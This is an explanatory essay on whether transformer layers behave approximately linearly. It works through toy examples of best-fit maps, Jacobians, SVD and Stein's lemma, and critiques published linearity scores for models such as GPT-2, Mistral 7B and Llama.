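# Are transformer layers approximately linear? What averaged Jacobians and singular value decompositions of the residual stream show

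## The residual stream and what "approximately linear" can mean

Today's large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a vector (a long list of numbers), and changes that vector in a stack of layers. It uses the final vector to predict the next token. Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. Every layer is a nonlinear function, so in general its output does not change in proportion to its input. Researchers have nonetheless described transformers as linear, or nearly so, and several groups have found that one matrix, the same for all inputs, predicts a layer's output with small error. This does not mean that studying the matrix is enough to understand the layer, because "linear" covers at least five different claims here, and good evidence for one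 can be no evidence for another.

### The layer equation

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the name *residual stream* to the vector that a transformer keeps at each token position. A layer does not replace this vector. It adds something to it:

h_next = h + f(h)

Here h is the activation (the value of the residual stream at one token on entering the layer) and f(h) is the layer update, the output minus the input. The h that passes through untouched is the skip connection. A layer consists of an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP, a small network that works on each token separately. (Some authors count these as two layers.) In most current models the update is

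f(h) = Attn(norm(h)) + MLP(norm(h + Attn(norm(h))))

Although the notation doesn't show it, f depends on the context as well as on h, because the attention part also takes in the vectors of the earlier tokens.

A transformer layer is nonlinear in its normalisation, attention and MLP, and Golden (2025) writes out each nonlinearity in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*. Normalisation divides a vector by a measure of its own size. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.85, 1.13), whereas a linear function would give twice as much for the second. Attention multiplies the tokens' vectors by fixed matrices and takes a weighted sum of the results. As Elhage and colleagues stress, this is linear if the weights are fixed, but the weights are themselves computed from products of the vectors, passed through an exponential function and scaled to sum to 1. The MLP has an activation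 function between its matrices. A common one is Swish(z) = z · sigmoid(z), where the sigmoid rises from 0 to 1. Swish leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero, so 5 becomes 4.97 and −5 becomes −0.03.

Each layer only adds to the stream, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the starting vector and all the updates so far. Elhage and colleagues concluded that it has a "deeply linear structure", setting normalisation aside as a scaling factor that varies with the input. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* objects that the stream is linear only in the list of updates, each with weight 1. If someone adds a vector v to the stream at one layer, the activation ten layers later does not simply shift by v, because every later update starts from a different input and changes too. A network with no skip connections is also "linear" in this sense,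 with weight 1 on the latest output and 0 on everything before it. The objection seems right. The additive structure does not determine whether f itself behaves anything like a matrix, so that has to be measured.

### Matrices that summarise a layer

A toy layer in two dimensions makes the measurements concrete. It leaves x alone and adds the positive part of x to y:

(x, y) → (x, y + max(x, 0))

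In this example, the population (the set of activations used to compute a summary) is (−2, 1), (−1, −2), (1, 2) and (2, −1). The corresponding outputs are (−2, 1), (−1, −2), (1, 3) and (2, 1).

The **best-fit linear map** is the matrix A with offset b that minimises the summed squared error Σ‖g − (Ah + b)‖² over the population, where g is the output that belongs to h. For the toy layer it predicts x_next = x and y_next = 0.5x + y + 0.75, which misses every one of the four outputs by 0.25. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, turned this error into a **linearity score**:

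score = 1 − Σ‖g − (Ah + b)‖² / Σ‖g − mean(g)‖²

The toy layer scores 1 − 0.25/22.75, or 0.989. For the layer update alone, without the skip connection, the score is 0.91.

The **per-input Jacobian** is the matrix of partial derivatives of the output with respect to the input at one activation. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, write it as J = I + ∂f/∂h, where the identity matrix I comes from the skip connection. With rows separated by a semicolon, the toy layer has J = [1 0; 0 1] wherever x is negative and J = [1 0; 1 1] wherever x is positive. Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, leave out the identity and compute a separate matrix for each pair of tokens, one whose vector changes and one whose output responds. Fernando and Guitchounts feed each layer a single token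 with no context, so their matrices don't include the influence of other tokens.

The **mean Jacobian** is the average of the per-input Jacobians, (1/N) Σ J(h). Fernando and Guitchounts average over 1,000 passages of Wikipedia text. For the toy population, the mean Jacobian is [1 0; 0.5 1], which matches the best-fit matrix only because the population is symmetric. If the activation (2, −1) moves to (5, −1), the mean Jacobian doesn't change, because the slope there is still 1. But the lower-left entry of the best-fit matrix rises from 0.5 to 0.74, because regression gives distant activations more influence.

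The **singular value decomposition** (SVD) writes any matrix as M = U S Vᵀ, which is a rotation (possibly with a reflection), a stretch along perpendicular axes, and another rotation. The stretch factors σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … are the singular values. The toy layer's mean Jacobian stretches one direction by 1.28 and shrinks the perpendicular one to 0.78. Both its eigenvalues equal 1, so they don't reveal the stretch. Singular values differ from the magnitudes of the eigenvalues in **non-normal** matrices, whose eigenvectors are not perpendicular. For example, the matrix [0.9 0; 1 0.5] has eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5, so repeated multiplication eventually shrinks every vector, but the first multiplication turns (1, 0) into (0.9, 1), which is 35% longer. Fernando and Guitchounts measure non-normality with the Henrici departure, √(‖J‖² − Σ|λ|²)/‖J‖, where ‖J‖² is the sum of squared entries and the λ are the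 eigenvalues. It is 0 for a normal matrix and 0.70 for this one.

One can also apply the SVD to a table of activations instead of to a map between layers. The resulting perpendicular directions form the **activation basis**, ordered by how much of the activations' squared size each carries. The toy layer's four inputs, centred on their mean, spread equally in all directions, but the direction (0.61, 0.80) carries 73% of the outputs' squared size and the perpendicular direction carries the other 27%.

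Two numbers condense such a list of singular values into a count of directions that matter:

effective rank = exp(−Σ p log p), with p = σ²/Σσ²

stable rank = Σσ² / σ₁²

For the toy inputs, the effective rank and the stable rank are both 2. For the outputs, the effective rank is 1.80 and the stable rank is 1.37. The terminology varies between papers. *The Effective Rank* (Roy and Vetterli, 2007) introduced the entropy formula with plain singular values, whereas Fernando and Guitchounts use squared ones. The original formula gives 1.94 for the same outputs. Ipsen and Saibaba (2024), in *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices*, note that "effective rank" is also used as another name for the stable rank. The differences between the measures grow with the size of the matrix. Ipsen and Saibaba give an example of a full-rank matrix in which each singular value is half the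 one before, and its stable rank never exceeds 4/3. For a large matrix of this kind, the effective rank is about 2.1 with squared values and 4 with Roy and Vetterli's original formula. Dimension counts from different papers are therefore comparable only if they use the same formula.

### Five claims called linearity

With these tools the claims separate:

1. **Population fit.** One matrix, with an offset, predicts the layer's outputs well across a population.
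2. **Local response.** Near one activation, the output changes in proportion to a small change in the input.
3. **Constant Jacobian.** The per-input Jacobian is nearly the same for all inputs.
4. **Exact reproduction.** For each input, some matrix turns that input into its output exactly.
5. **Straight path.** An activation moves in nearly the same direction at layer after layer.

Another claim is that concepts are directions in activation space. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) describes activations as sparse linear combinations of features. This is a claim about what activations contain, not about what layers do to them.

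A constant Jacobian is the most demanding of the five. If the Jacobian is the same everywhere, the layer is a matrix plus an offset, which implies both population fit and local response. But we can only check the Jacobian at sampled activations, and agreement there is a weaker condition. Suppose a layer adds 1 to y when x is near 0 and adds nothing when x is near −2 or 2. The amount added is constant around each of these three values, so the Jacobians there are identical, but no linear map fits the layer's output at all three.

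Every smooth function has local response for small enough changes, so the important question is how large a change the Jacobian can predict accurately. At the toy activation (1, 2), lowering x by 0.5 lowers the second output by 0.5, as the Jacobian predicts. The Jacobian also predicts that lowering x by 3 lowers the second output by 3, but the output falls by only 1.

A good linear fit across a population of activations does not imply a constant Jacobian. The toy layer scores 0.989, yet the lower-left entry of its Jacobian is 0 at two of the activations and 1 at the other two. The mismatch can be much larger. If a layer instead adds 0.01 · sin(10,000x) to y, no output differs from its input by more than 0.01, so the linearity score on the same population is above 0.9999, while the derivative with respect to x swings between −100 and 100. Trained transformers need not behave like that, but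 a high score cannot rule it out. In *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, Kayal and Dashti (2026) fit a single linear map to the transitions between all of a model's layers and call a low error a stronger statement than linearity near a single state. That is hard to agree with, because a low error covers more activations but does not establish how the model behaves near any one of them.

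Exact reproduction is the weakest claim because it holds for every function. For any nonzero input h with output g, the matrix g hᵀ/‖h‖² maps h to g. For example, if a layer squares each coordinate, (x, y) → (x², y²), the matrix [x 0; 0 y] reproduces its output exactly at every input. But the Jacobian is [2x 0; 0 2y], so the reproducing matrix gets the response to a small change wrong by a factor of two. The Jacobian also varies with the input, and the linearity score on the four toy activations is exactly 0. A reproducing matrix can exist even where the layer has no proportional response to small changes. If the output jumps at x = 1, the layer has a reproducing matrix there but no derivative.

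The way such a matrix is built can make it informative. Golden freezes the normalisation factor, the attention weights and the switching part of the activation function at their values for one input, and calls the resulting matrix the detached Jacobian. It reproduces a model's output with a relative error of about one in a million. He notes that this holds only at that exact input, so each new input needs a new matrix. For example, freezing the Swish function at z = 1 gives a factor of 0.73, which produces the right output there, but the function's true slope is 0.93, so the frozen version is wrong at nearby inputs.

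Straightness is a property of a different object, the path one activation takes through many layers. Aubry and colleagues measure it with a line-shape score. They rescale every layer update to length 1, lay the updates end to end, and divide the number of layers by the distance from start to finish, so a perfectly straight path scores 1. The average over more than 30 language models was 4.25, compared with 6.54 for the same kinds of model before training. They describe this as a considerable degree of linearity. The paths are straighter than chance, but a 32-layer path whose steps are all perpendicular to each other would score √32, about 5.7, so 4.25 is still some way from a straight line. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) divides the length of the path by the direct distance between its ends, without rescaling the steps. Pandey, Singh and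 Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, average the vectors of a prompt's tokens and then measure the angle between successive updates. Mean turns in three small models were 0.71 to 0.83 radians (41 to 48 degrees) on reasoning and analogy prompts but only 0.27 to 0.31 on simple rewordings, which suggests that straightness depends on the input as well as the model.

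Even a perfectly straight path would not show whether the layers are linear functions. Suppose every layer adds x² to y and leaves x unchanged. Each activation then moves straight up in equal steps and has a line-shape score of 1. But a single such layer scores 0.69 for population fit on the toy activations, and the lower-left entry of its Jacobian ranges from −4 to 4. If x² is replaced with a function of x that jumps, the path stays straight, but local response fails at the jump. Linear layers can also produce a curved path. A layer that rotates the plane by 30 degrees is exactly a matrix multiplication, and twelve of them in a row carry an activation around a circle to its starting point.

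### A population's question and a single prompt's

A best-fit map and a mean Jacobian both describe a layer over many activations. The best-fit map is the matrix that comes closest to what the layer does to all of them, and the mean Jacobian gives the layer's average response to a small change. Someone studying a single prompt usually wants to know what the layer did to one activation, and what it would have done if that activation had been slightly different. The layer update gives the first exactly, without a matrix, and the per-input Jacobian gives the second for small changes. A matrix computed over the population describes either one only to the extent that this activation resembles the rest. In the toy population, for example, the mean slope is 0.5, but the slope isn't 0.5 at any of the four activations.

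Sometimes a researcher wants the average Jacobian. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, which multiplies an activation by the mean Jacobian from its layer to the final layer and decodes the result into tokens. The argument for averaging is that a Jacobian from one prompt mixes the model's general disposition to put a concept into words with the particular use of that concept in the current context, and that averaging over a thousand prompts isolates the disposition. A researcher studying a single prompt may be more interested in the context-specific part, which averaging removes.

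A population score also does not give the size of the error on a single token. Razzhigaev and colleagues found that in some layers of OPT-1.3B, an older open model, the errors of the linear fit have a long tail, and they suspect that a few tokens processed in a strongly nonlinear way have a large influence on the model's behavior. A layer can score 0.99 and still have a few such tokens, and the score does not show which tokens they are.

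## When a nonlinear layer looks linear on average

In the toy layer, the best-fit matrix and the mean Jacobian were identical until one activation moved from (2, −1) to (5, −1). They can differ because regression uses only the layer's outputs and the mean Jacobian uses only its slopes. For one kind of population, though, the two must agree however nonlinear the layer is. This agreement is a reason to treat an averaged Jacobian as a summary of a layer, but it comes from the shape of the population, so it isn't evidence that the layer is approximately linear.

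### Stein's lemma

The population in question is the Gaussian one, whose values follow the bell curve. In one dimension, with mean μ and variance σ², the bell curve p(h) has a slope proportional to its own height:

p′(h) = −(h − μ) p(h) / σ²

Let g(h) be the layer's output. Integration by parts moves the derivative from g to p, and the property above then removes it:

mean slope = ∫ g′ p dh = −∫ g p′ dh = (1/σ²) ∫ (h − μ) g p dh = Cov(g, h) / Var(h)

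Cov(g, h), the covariance, is the average product of the two quantities' deviations from their means. The last expression is the standard formula for a regression slope, so the mean slope and the regression slope are the same number. This result is Stein's lemma. The same steps in many dimensions give

E[J] = Cov(g, h) C⁻¹ = A

where E is the average over the population, C is the covariance matrix of the activations and A is the best-fit matrix. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, apply the lemma to the Jacobian lens. They conclude that its averaged matrix approximates the best linear prediction of the final layer's activations from an earlier one.

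The lemma holds for functions with kinks, such as max(h, 0), but not for functions with jumps. A function that outputs −1 for negative h and 1 for positive h has slope 0 everywhere except at the jump, but its regression slope on a Gaussian population with variance 1 is 0.80.

The equality also requires g to depend on h alone, a condition that matters more for transformers. Suppose a layer copies a number c from an earlier token, and c has a correlation of 0.8 with h (both with variance 1). The regression slope is 0.8, but changing h does not change the output, so the Jacobian is 0. *Linear Regression in a Nonlinear World* (Kunievsky, 2025) gives the general condition that whatever else influences the output must be independent of the input. Yan and colleagues treat the rest of the network as a function of a single activation. In a real transformer, the other tokens also affect the output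 and are rarely independent of that activation, so Gaussian activations alone would not guarantee the equality.

### Populations on which the two matrices differ

Suppose half the activations are tightly clustered at −1 and the other half at +1, and the layer computes tanh(10h), a smooth step from −1 to 1. The outputs are almost exactly −1 and 1, so regression gives slope 1 and a perfect fit. But the function is flat at both clusters, so the mean Jacobian is less than one ten-millionth. On a Gaussian population with mean 0 and variance 1, the regression slope and the mean Jacobian would both be 0.79. About three quarters of the mean Jacobian would come from the 8% of activations within 0.1 of zero, where the step is steep.

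A theorem by Yitzhaki, which Kunievsky restates and extends, explains the difference. In one dimension a regression slope is always a weighted average of the function's slopes, with weights

w(t) = P(h > t) · (E[h | h > t] − μ) / Var(h)

For a Gaussian population, w(t) is the Gaussian density, so regression weights the slope at each point by the density of activations there, and Stein's lemma follows. For the two clusters, w(t) is 0.5 everywhere between −1 and 1. Regression therefore puts all its weight on the gap between them, which the mean Jacobian excludes because it contains no activations. Smaller departures from a Gaussian have smaller effects. If h is spread evenly between −1 and 1 and the layer computes h³, the mean slope is 1 and the regression slope is 0.6, because regression gives little weight to the steep ends.

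With several coordinates, a regression coefficient may not be an average of slopes. Kunievsky shows that it remains one if the other coordinates predict the coordinate of interest linearly, and otherwise contains a bias term. For example, a layer might compute |x| from x when an earlier layer has already stored |x| in another input coordinate, y. Regression then fits perfectly with a coefficient of 0 for x and 1 for y. But the layer's output does not depend on y, so the Jacobian's entry for y is 0 at every activation, and the regression matrix would wrongly predict that editing y changes the output.

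Yan and colleagues give an exact formula for the gap on any population with a smooth density:

A − E[J] = E[(g − E[g]) r(h)ᵀ], with r(h) = ∇log p(h) + C⁻¹(h − μ)

The vector r(h) is zero everywhere only if the population is Gaussian. The gap also vanishes if g is linear, so a small gap could have either cause. To get the total error of an averaged Jacobian, Yan and colleagues add the squared entries of the gap to the squared error of the best-fit map. This is correct only if the activations have variance 1 in every direction. In general, the gap term should be the average of ‖(A − E[J])(h − μ)‖², which gives more weight to a mismatch in directions where activations vary a lot. They report that in Qwen3-8B, an open model, both errors shrink as the starting layer approaches the final layer, and they use this to explain why the Jacobian lens reads early layers poorly. They describe the work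 as still in progress.

### The score of the identity matrix

A layer's output contains its input, and this alone can produce a high linearity score. Suppose the activations have variance 1 and the layer update has variance 0.04 and is uncorrelated with the input. The output then has variance 1.04. Predicting that the output equals the input, which means using the identity matrix, leaves an error of 0.04, so the score is

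1 − 0.04/1.04 = 1/1.04 ≈ 0.96

The best-fit map can do no better, because an update that is uncorrelated with the input has no linear part to fit. For example, the layer g(h) = h + |h|/3 has almost exactly these variances when h is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Its update, |h|/3, is nonlinear and uncorrelated with h, but the layer still scores 0.96.

More generally, the skip connection adds nothing to the error of the best fit, since a matrix reproduces it exactly. The error for the layer is therefore the same as the error for the update, and only the variance in the denominator changes:

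1 − score(layer) = (1 − score(update)) · Var(update) / Var(output)

The toy layer's two scores from the previous section, 0.989 and 0.91, satisfy this relation. If the output has 26 times the variance of the update, as in the example here, a layer score of 0.99 corresponds to an update score of 0.74, and a layer score of 0.96 corresponds to an update score of about 0. A linearity score therefore means little without the identity matrix's score for comparison or, better, the score of the update alone.

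### Slopes that cancel

The layer h + |h|/3 has slope 4/3 where h is positive and 2/3 where it is negative. On a population symmetric about zero, its mean Jacobian is 1, the same as if the layer did nothing, although no activation has slope 1. The function |h|, which has no skip connection, has slope +1 or −1 everywhere except zero, so a small change in h produces an equally large change in the output. On the same population, however, its mean slope and regression slope are both 0. Stein's lemma guarantees that the two slopes are equal if the population is Gaussian, but their shared value of 0 does not show that the output depends on h.

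Averaging JᵀJ instead of J avoids the cancellation. For any direction v of length 1, vᵀE[JᵀJ]v is the average of ‖Jv‖², the squared length of the layer's response to a small step along v. Squares cannot be negative, so responses in opposite directions add up. For |h| the average is 1. The comparison with the mean Jacobian is also informative, because

E[JᵀJ] − E[J]ᵀE[J] = E[(J − E[J])ᵀ(J − E[J])]

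measures how much the Jacobian varies between inputs. It is 0 only if the Jacobian is the same for all of them. For h + |h|/3 it is 10/9 − 1, or 1/9.

*Chaos in reason* (2026) uses a squared quantity of this kind, trace(JJᵀ)/D with D the number of coordinates, to measure how strongly an MLP expands small differences between activations. Squaring discards the direction of the response, so the functions h, −h and |h| all have an average squared slope of 1. JᵀJ can therefore identify the input directions to which a layer is sensitive, but it cannot replace the mean Jacobian for predicting where the output will move.

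### The offset

A Jacobian describes changes, so turning it into a prediction of the output takes a starting point. The first-order expansion around an activation h₀ is

g(h) ≈ g(h₀) + J(h₀)(h − h₀) = J(h₀)h + [g(h₀) − J(h₀)h₀]

The bracketed term is an offset, and multiplying h by J alone drops it. For g(h) = h² at h₀ = 3, the slope is 6 and the offset is −9. At h₀, the full expansion gives the correct output, 9, while the slope times the input gives 18.

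The best-fit map has an offset b = E[g] − Aμ, which in the toy layer is the 0.75 in the second coordinate. Dropping the offset lowers the linearity score from 0.989 to 0.89, although the matrix stays the same. Yan and colleagues' formula for the Jacobian lens has no offset, only a normalisation between the multiplication and the decoding. So even if the mean Jacobian equalled the best-fit matrix, the lens would differ from the best linear prediction by a fixed vector at each layer. Subtracting one activation's prediction from another's before the normalisation cancels that vector, but the vector can change which tokens rank highest in a single readout.

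### How much of an MLP the linear term carries

Stein's lemma also makes it possible to compute the best-fit map of an MLP from its weights, without running data through it. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, do this for MLPs with one hidden layer. If the inputs are Gaussian, the number that enters each hidden unit is Gaussian too, and the lemma reduces the unit's contribution to its mean slope. The best-fit matrix is

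A = W₂ · diag(mean slopes) · W₁

where W₁ and W₂ are the MLP's two weight matrices. For the activation function ReLU, which is max(z, 0), the mean slope is simply the fraction of inputs on which z is positive. Belrose and Rigg derive similar formulas for quadratic approximations and for gated units, the kind of MLP that many recent transformers use. They also cover populations made of several Gaussian clusters, by adding the covariance within the clusters to the covariance between the clusters' means. In the tanh example above, the second part supplies the whole regression slope.

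The share of the output's variance that the linear term carries depends heavily on where the inputs fall. Applying the ReLU formulas to a single unit whose input has variance 1 gives:

| Mean input to the unit | Mean slope | Linear share | Linear and quadratic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.02 | 9% | 35% |
| −1 | 0.16 | 37% | 80% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 73% | 97% |
| 1 | 0.84 | 94% | 98% |
| 2 | 0.98 | 99% | over 99% |

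A unit that is nearly always on is close to linear. One that is nearly always off is close to constant, but its small variance comes from rare activations, which a straight line predicts badly. The last column uses a Hermite expansion, which rewrites a function as a sum of polynomials that are uncorrelated with each other when the input is Gaussian. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) use the same expansion in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* and note that cutting it off at a given degree gives the best polynomial approximation of that degree in squared error.

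Belrose and Rigg tested their approximations on a small network trained on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. The quadratic approximation explained over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. That is close to the 97% for a single ReLU unit centred at zero, so the shape of ReLU might account for much of the result. (The exact closed-form solution required too much computation, so they started from the formula for standard Gaussian inputs and finished the fit by training on samples.) They report that as the network moved from mostly linear features to quadratic ones, the share of variance left unexplained by the linear approximation began to rise sharply between 500 and 1,000 training steps and kept rising until about step 4,000, while the share left unexplained by the quadratic approximation barely changed.

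A linear approximation can identify directions that a network depends on even when it does not reproduce the network's output. Belrose and Rigg took the SVD of the linear approximation and removed its leading input directions from the test images. Removing four cut the original network's accuracy to below 50%, and removing all ten brought it close to chance, although people could still read the digits.

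These results don't establish the linear share in a language model. Belrose and Rigg leave transformers to future work. *How Data Mixing Shapes In-Context Learning* (2025) gives conditions under which a polynomial of finite degree can replace the activation function in a theoretical transformer without changing how well it generalises, but those conditions again include Gaussian assumptions, and the polynomial may be nonlinear. Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, fits matrices with offsets to the MLPs of trained language models, but does so by regression on real text and measures how much they worsen the model's predictions.

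The assumption of Gaussian inputs is also harder to justify after the first layer, because a nonlinear function of a Gaussian variable is generally not Gaussian. Wu and colleagues handle this in random MLPs by tracking additional statistics of the activations called cumulants, which from third order upwards measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian. They conjecture that with cumulants up to order K, the relative squared error is at most proportional to (depth/width)^K, so the approximation would improve with width and worsen with depth. Their result does not cover the structure that training can add to random weights.

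### Multiplying averages over depth

By the chain rule, the Jacobian of several layers at one input is the product of the layers' Jacobians along that input's path. The average of this product over inputs generally differs from the product of the layers' average Jacobians. Suppose two successive layers each have slope 2 on half of the inputs and slope 0 on the other half. If they have slope 2 on the same inputs, the combined slope is 4 on half of the inputs and 0 on the rest, so its mean is 2. Each layer's mean slope is 1, so the product of the means is 1. If each layer instead has slope 2 where the other has slope 0, the combined slope is always 0, but the product of the means is still 1. The difference is the covariance between the two layers' slopes, which can be positive or negative.

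Small differences in slope between inputs compound over depth. Suppose all 32 layers have slope 1.1 on the same half of the inputs and 0.9 on the other half. Each layer's mean slope is 1, so the product of the means is also 1. But the slope through all 32 layers is about 21 for the first half and 0.03 for the second, with a mean of about 10.6. The product of the means would be correct if the layers' slopes varied independently, but they all depend on the same input. Haas, Gatine and colleagues (2026), in *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate*, make this explicit for ReLU MLPs without offsets, where each input determines which units are active in every layer, and this fixes every layer's Jacobian.

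Best-fit maps do not compose reliably either. If a first layer computes h³ on a Gaussian population with mean 0 and variance 1 and a second takes the cube root, the best-fit slopes are 3 and 0.2, with product 0.6. But the two layers together return h unchanged, so the correct slope is 1. A summary of several layers therefore has to come from fitting one map across all of them, or from differentiating across all of them and then averaging, as the Jacobian lens does.

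Theory about deep Jacobians mostly concerns the product for one input. A useful quantity there is the average growth of a singular value's logarithm per layer, because logarithms turn products into sums. If 32 slopes are each 1.1 or 0.9 independently, the mean product is 1, but a typical product, with 16 of each, is only 0.85. Haas and colleagues prove that in deep products of random weight matrices with random on/off patterns, the logarithm of each leading singular value grows at a constant rate per layer, and that each of these rates, called Lyapunov exponents, is strictly smaller than the one before. The ratio between one singular value and the next therefore shrinks towards zero with depth, and a few directions come to dominate the network's response. (Earlier theory, by their account, mostly described the overall distribution of singular values in infinitely wide random networks.)

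They also show that such separation makes singular vectors align, so that the output directions that dominate the whole product come close to those that dominate its later part alone. In random products with all units active, a correlation measure of alignment between the full product and its later half rose from 0.26 at depth 2 to 0.84 at depth 20. After training on MNIST with fixed on/off patterns, the logarithms still grew roughly in proportion to depth, and the singular values split into two clusters.

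These networks have no skip connections, and skip connections can slow the separation considerably. If the growth rates of two directions differ by 0.1 per layer, the ratio of their singular values falls to 0.04 after 32 layers, but with a difference of 0.01 it is still 0.73. Finding out which case applies to trained transformers requires measuring their Jacobian products. Even if the Jacobian is concentrated at every input, the mean may not be. If half of the inputs have the Jacobian [1 0; 0 0] and the other half have [0 0; 0 1], only one direction matters at each input, but the mean is [0.5 0; 0 0.5], which scales all directions equally.

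## Fitting a linear map between layers by regression

Regression needs only the activations before and after a layer, not derivatives or a Gaussian population. Most claims that transformers are nearly linear rest on the score of a best-fit linear map. Besides the layer itself, that score depends on whether the matrix predicts the whole output or only the update, how many tokens there are per dimension, whether the map is scored on the same tokens used to fit it, and whether a few very large coordinates supply most of the variance.

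### The 0.99 between adjacent layers

Razzhigaev and colleagues start from two tables, X and Y, which hold the activations of the same tokens at two adjacent layers, one token per row. They subtract the mean of each column, so the linear map needs no offset, and divide each table by the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The linearity score is 1 minus the minimum of ‖XA − Y‖² over all matrices A. It generalises Procrustes similarity, which measures how well one set of points matches another after the best rotation or reflection. A layer that doubles one direction and halves another would have a reduced Procrustes similarity but a full linearity score, because A can be any matrix.

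They applied the score to GPT, Llama, OPT, BLOOM and other decoders (models that generate text one token at a time). All layers scored close to 1, and the headline figure is 0.99. When they subtracted the input from the output and scored the update alone, the score dropped considerably. They explain this by saying that updates are small next to the stream, which fits the skip-connection arithmetic of the previous section. But they don't report the identity matrix's score for comparison or state how many tokens went into the scores, and they don't test the matrices on new tokens. They call the near-linearity exclusive to decoders in the abstract, but report no scores for encoders, which also have skip connections.

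A follow-up paper, *LLM-Microscope* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025), examines nonlinearity token by token. It reports a strong correlation between linearity and how much context a token's vector carries, and finds that punctuation and words like "the" carry a surprising amount of it.

### The update without the skip connection

In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) scored only the layer update. In Mistral 7B, a 32-layer model, the score rose from 0.17 in the first layer to 0.58 in layer 15 (counting from 0), 0.64 in layer 25 and 0.93 in the last. In the 12-layer GPT-2, it was about 0.95 in every layer. Salfati interprets the rise in Mistral as a sign that early layers build features nonlinearly and late layers refine them almost linearly.

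Two features of Salfati's method give reason to doubt these numbers. The fit predicts only enough directions of the update to account for 95% of its squared size, so no score can go much above 0.95. GPT-2's scores are at that ceiling throughout, so the method could not have detected differences between its layers. The formula also does not subtract the update's mean, so it gives credit for predicting a constant part of the update, which a centred score would not.

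The number of tokens is a bigger problem, because Salfati fitted and scored the regression on the same 8,192 tokens. With n tokens and d dimensions, ordinary regression scores about d/n on the tokens it was fitted to, even if the outputs are unrelated to the inputs. For Mistral, which has 4,096 dimensions, that is 0.5, so a score of 0.58 is hard to distinguish from chance. Salfati's regression penalises large matrix entries, which lowers the chance level by an amount that depends on the strength of the penalty. If activations grow with depth, a fixed penalty would also constrain the fit most in the early layers, which could explain part of the rise.

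The 0.17 in Mistral's first layer may also reflect the influence of context. That layer receives the same vector for every occurrence of a token, but its update depends on the other tokens through attention, so no function of that vector alone, linear or not, could fully predict the update. A low score for a whole layer therefore doesn't separate nonlinearity from the influence of other tokens.

### Text and image tokens

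In *MLLM-Microscope*, Mussabayev and Mussabayev (2026) extended the linearity score to models that accept images as well as text. They ran 16 school science questions through LLaVA-NeXT and OmniFusion, both built on Mistral 7B, and scored text and image tokens separately. They report almost perfect linearity for both. For image tokens, the score declined slightly with depth in LLaVA-NeXT but not in OmniFusion, which processes images more heavily before passing them to the language model. They suggest that this preprocessing reduces the amount of nonlinear computation the layers need to do.

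The result for text follows from the sample size. The text sample had 1,563 tokens in 4,096 dimensions. When there are fewer tokens than dimensions and no input is a linear combination of the others, a matrix can fit any set of outputs exactly, so the score is 1 whatever the layer does. The 21,964 image tokens are a better sample, though still a small one for a matrix of this size.

| Fit | Tokens | Dimensions | Score expected for unrelated outputs |
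|---|---|---|---|
| Salfati, GPT-2 | 8,192 | 768 | 0.09 |
| Salfati, Mistral 7B | 8,192 | 4,096 | 0.50 |
| Mussabayev and Mussabayev, text | 1,563 | 4,096 | 1 |
| Mussabayev and Mussabayev, images | 21,964 | 4,096 | 0.19 |

The last column is for ordinary regression without a penalty.

Mussabayev and Mussabayev also conclude that the updates themselves are highly linear. Their formula for the update subtracts X from Y but does not rescale the difference, so it minimises

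‖XA − (Y − X)‖² = ‖X(A + I) − Y‖²

Since A can be any matrix, so can A + I, and the minimum is the same as for the full layer. For the toy layer, this formula would again give 0.989 instead of 0.91. Unless the code differs from the printed formula, there is no separate evidence for the conclusion about updates.

### A few large coordinates

Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, avoids most of these problems. Whipp fits only the MLP, whose output depends only on one token's vector, and leaves out the skip connection. Whipp then scores the fit on a held-out fifth of about 15,000 tokens. Whipp tests three models, GPT-2, Pythia-160m and llama-160m, each with 12 layers and 768 dimensions.

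The scores vary widely across layers. In GPT-2 they start at 0.79, reach 0.996 in layer 2, fall to 0.22 in layer 8 and end at 0.71. Pythia's drop from 0.92 to 0.45 between its first two layers and end at 0.99, and llama-160m is most linear near its first and last layers. GPT-2 and Pythia use the same activation function, so Whipp concludes that training determines how linear an MLP is. This agrees with the calculation for a single ReLU unit, whose linear share depended on where its inputs fell. The pattern across layers barely changed when Whipp replaced Wikipedia text with *Moby-Dick* or a book of mathematical puzzles (correlations of 0.95 to 0.99). Individual scores are less certain. GPT-2's layer 10 scored 0.67 in the main survey, 0.74 with twice as many tokens and 0.43 as an average over five different splits of the data.

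When Whipp scored each of the 768 output coordinates separately, the median for the MLP with the 0.996 overall score was only 0.16. The overall score weights coordinates by their variance, and a single direction dominates the variance in this MLP. If all the other directions scored 0.16, that one would have to carry about 99.5% of the variance. The first MLP in Pythia has a lower overall score, 0.92, but its median coordinate scores 0.89. To reach 90% of the overall score, a matrix needs 376 directions for the Pythia MLP and one for GPT-2's layer 2.

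The score is also a poor measure of how well the map predicts the output for individual tokens. GPT-2's layer 1 had a score of 0.95, but the average cosine between the predicted and actual output was 0.65, an angle of about 49 degrees. Layer 10 had a lower score, 0.74, but a higher average cosine, 0.85.

The same weighting affects the score of 0.99 between adjacent layers. Salfati found that two of GPT-2's 768 directions account for 90% of the stream's variance after layer 3. If a later layer leaves those two directions nearly unchanged, its score will be at least about 0.9, however it changes the other 766.

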